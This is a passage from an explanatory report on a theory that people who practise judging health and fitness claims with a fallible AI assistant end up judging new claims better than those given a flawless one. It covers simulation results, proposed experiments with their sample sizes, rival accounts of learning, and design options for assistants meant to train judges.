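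Trattner has no human data for the theory, only simulations. Simulated people practised 24 claims over three weekly sessions and took a test without the assistant 90 days later. When they could copy the verdict, an assistant that erred left them a median of 3.6 points more accurate than one that was always right. Describing a flawless assistant as fallible added only 2.4 points, because a run of right verdicts gradually removed the doubt. Requiring a check with the flawless assistant added 5.8 points. The sizes of these effects depend heavily on the simulation's settings, and the simulated people were bound to benefit from checks because Trattner had built them to learn that way.

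A direct test would randomly assign people to a flawless or a fallible assistant, let them copy its verdicts, correct every mistake, and test them months later. If the people with the fallible assistant noticed its mistakes but still judged new claims no better, that would count against the paradox. Records of what they did could show where the theory failed, for example whether they doubted the assistant without checking more often, or checked more often without remembering more.

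The explanation for the paradox needs a different test. In the strict version of the theory, doubt helps only because it makes people check. If the task already requires them to check, telling them that the assistant makes mistakes should make no difference to their later judgement. If it does improve their judgement, doubt must also help in some other way, perhaps by making people read more carefully.

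This second test would need a large sample. In Trattner's simulations, when checks were required, doubt that increased learning from each check up to threefold changed the final score by only 0.5 to 1.4 points. A study would need about 530 people per group to rule out a difference of 2 points, and about 2,100 per group to rule out 1 point. A null result from a study of ordinary size would therefore not rule out the main rival explanation.

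Existing experiments also don't settle whether a fallible assistant leaves better judges than a flawless one. The month-long news study and Trattner's study of health claims tested only assistants that were right about every item people saw. People did learn in the exercise experiment, where the AI was wrong on four choices out of 14, but that experiment had no flawless assistant for comparison.

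### Rival accounts and what to build

Trattner compares the theory with eight simpler or broader accounts of what people take away from practice. Each implies something different about how to design an assistant meant to train judges.

| If people learn from... | A training assistant should... |
|---|---|
| their own checks, whatever prompts them (strict theory) | require a check; it can then be as accurate as possible |
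| checks and explanations, especially when they have doubts | require a check and regularly remind people how often it errs |
| nothing; they only become more suspicious | avoid relying on errors or warnings, which would only lower trust in true claims |
| the verdicts, which they remember | cover the most important claims, since nothing carries over to new ones |
| correct explanations, with or without a check | explain well; it needn't ask anything |
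| tasks that make them produce an answer | require a check; its reliability doesn't matter |
| seeing wrong verdicts corrected | make some mistakes and correct each one |
| demanding tasks and corrected mistakes, separately | require a check and also include corrected mistakes |
| effort of any kind | set demanding work, whether or not it involves the evidence |

The evidence suggests that some of these accounts are incomplete. Correct explanations alone don't seem to be enough, because the nutrition explanations taught less with a recommendation than without one. In the Althea experiment, people kept some of the corrections but showed no advantage on new claims, as we would expect if they had only remembered verdicts. But people in other studies still used rules about medical treatments a year after learning them, so some training teaches more than verdicts.

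Requiring a check looks like the safest choice, because five of the nine accounts predict that it will help and none predicts harm. Deliberate mistakes are harder to justify, because fewer accounts support them and a person who misses the correction may leave with a false belief. A real assistant makes mistakes anyway, so its designers can tell users its true error rate and repeat it at each session. Under the theory, a general notice that AI can make mistakes would probably do little, since it gives no rate and users give it less weight as they see correct verdicts.

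A training session on the sports drink could combine these features. The assistant would show the person the claim and the trial, ask for a verdict, and then ask which change to the trial would alter the conclusion. The person would then learn from a separate source whether they were right, which rule applies, and why the most common mistake is wrong. Over several weeks, they would judge similar claims on other topics, including enough true ones to show whether people were only becoming more suspicious. Each part has some support from an experiment or the theory, but nobody has tested the combination.

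This would suit training better than daily work, because it is slow and needs claims whose answers someone already knows. Trattner's theory does not cover everyday use, where an assistant's mistakes may go unnoticed. An organisation could mix a few claims with known answers into its reviewers' ordinary work, though the reviewers would still judge most cases without learning whether they were right.

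Some kinds of assistance might also suit some people better than others. In the nutrition experiments, people who enjoy hard thinking learned more from explanations without recommendations (0.39) than people who don't (0.26). In the exercise experiment, people who said they were willing to consider opposing views scored 52% after contrastive explanations, and the others scored 42%.

Anyone who builds such an assistant should check that it teaches better than a good answer key with explanations, which would cost less. In the nutrition experiment where the AI taught best, people learned about as much (0.32 against 0.34) when they answered without AI and then read whether they were right and why.
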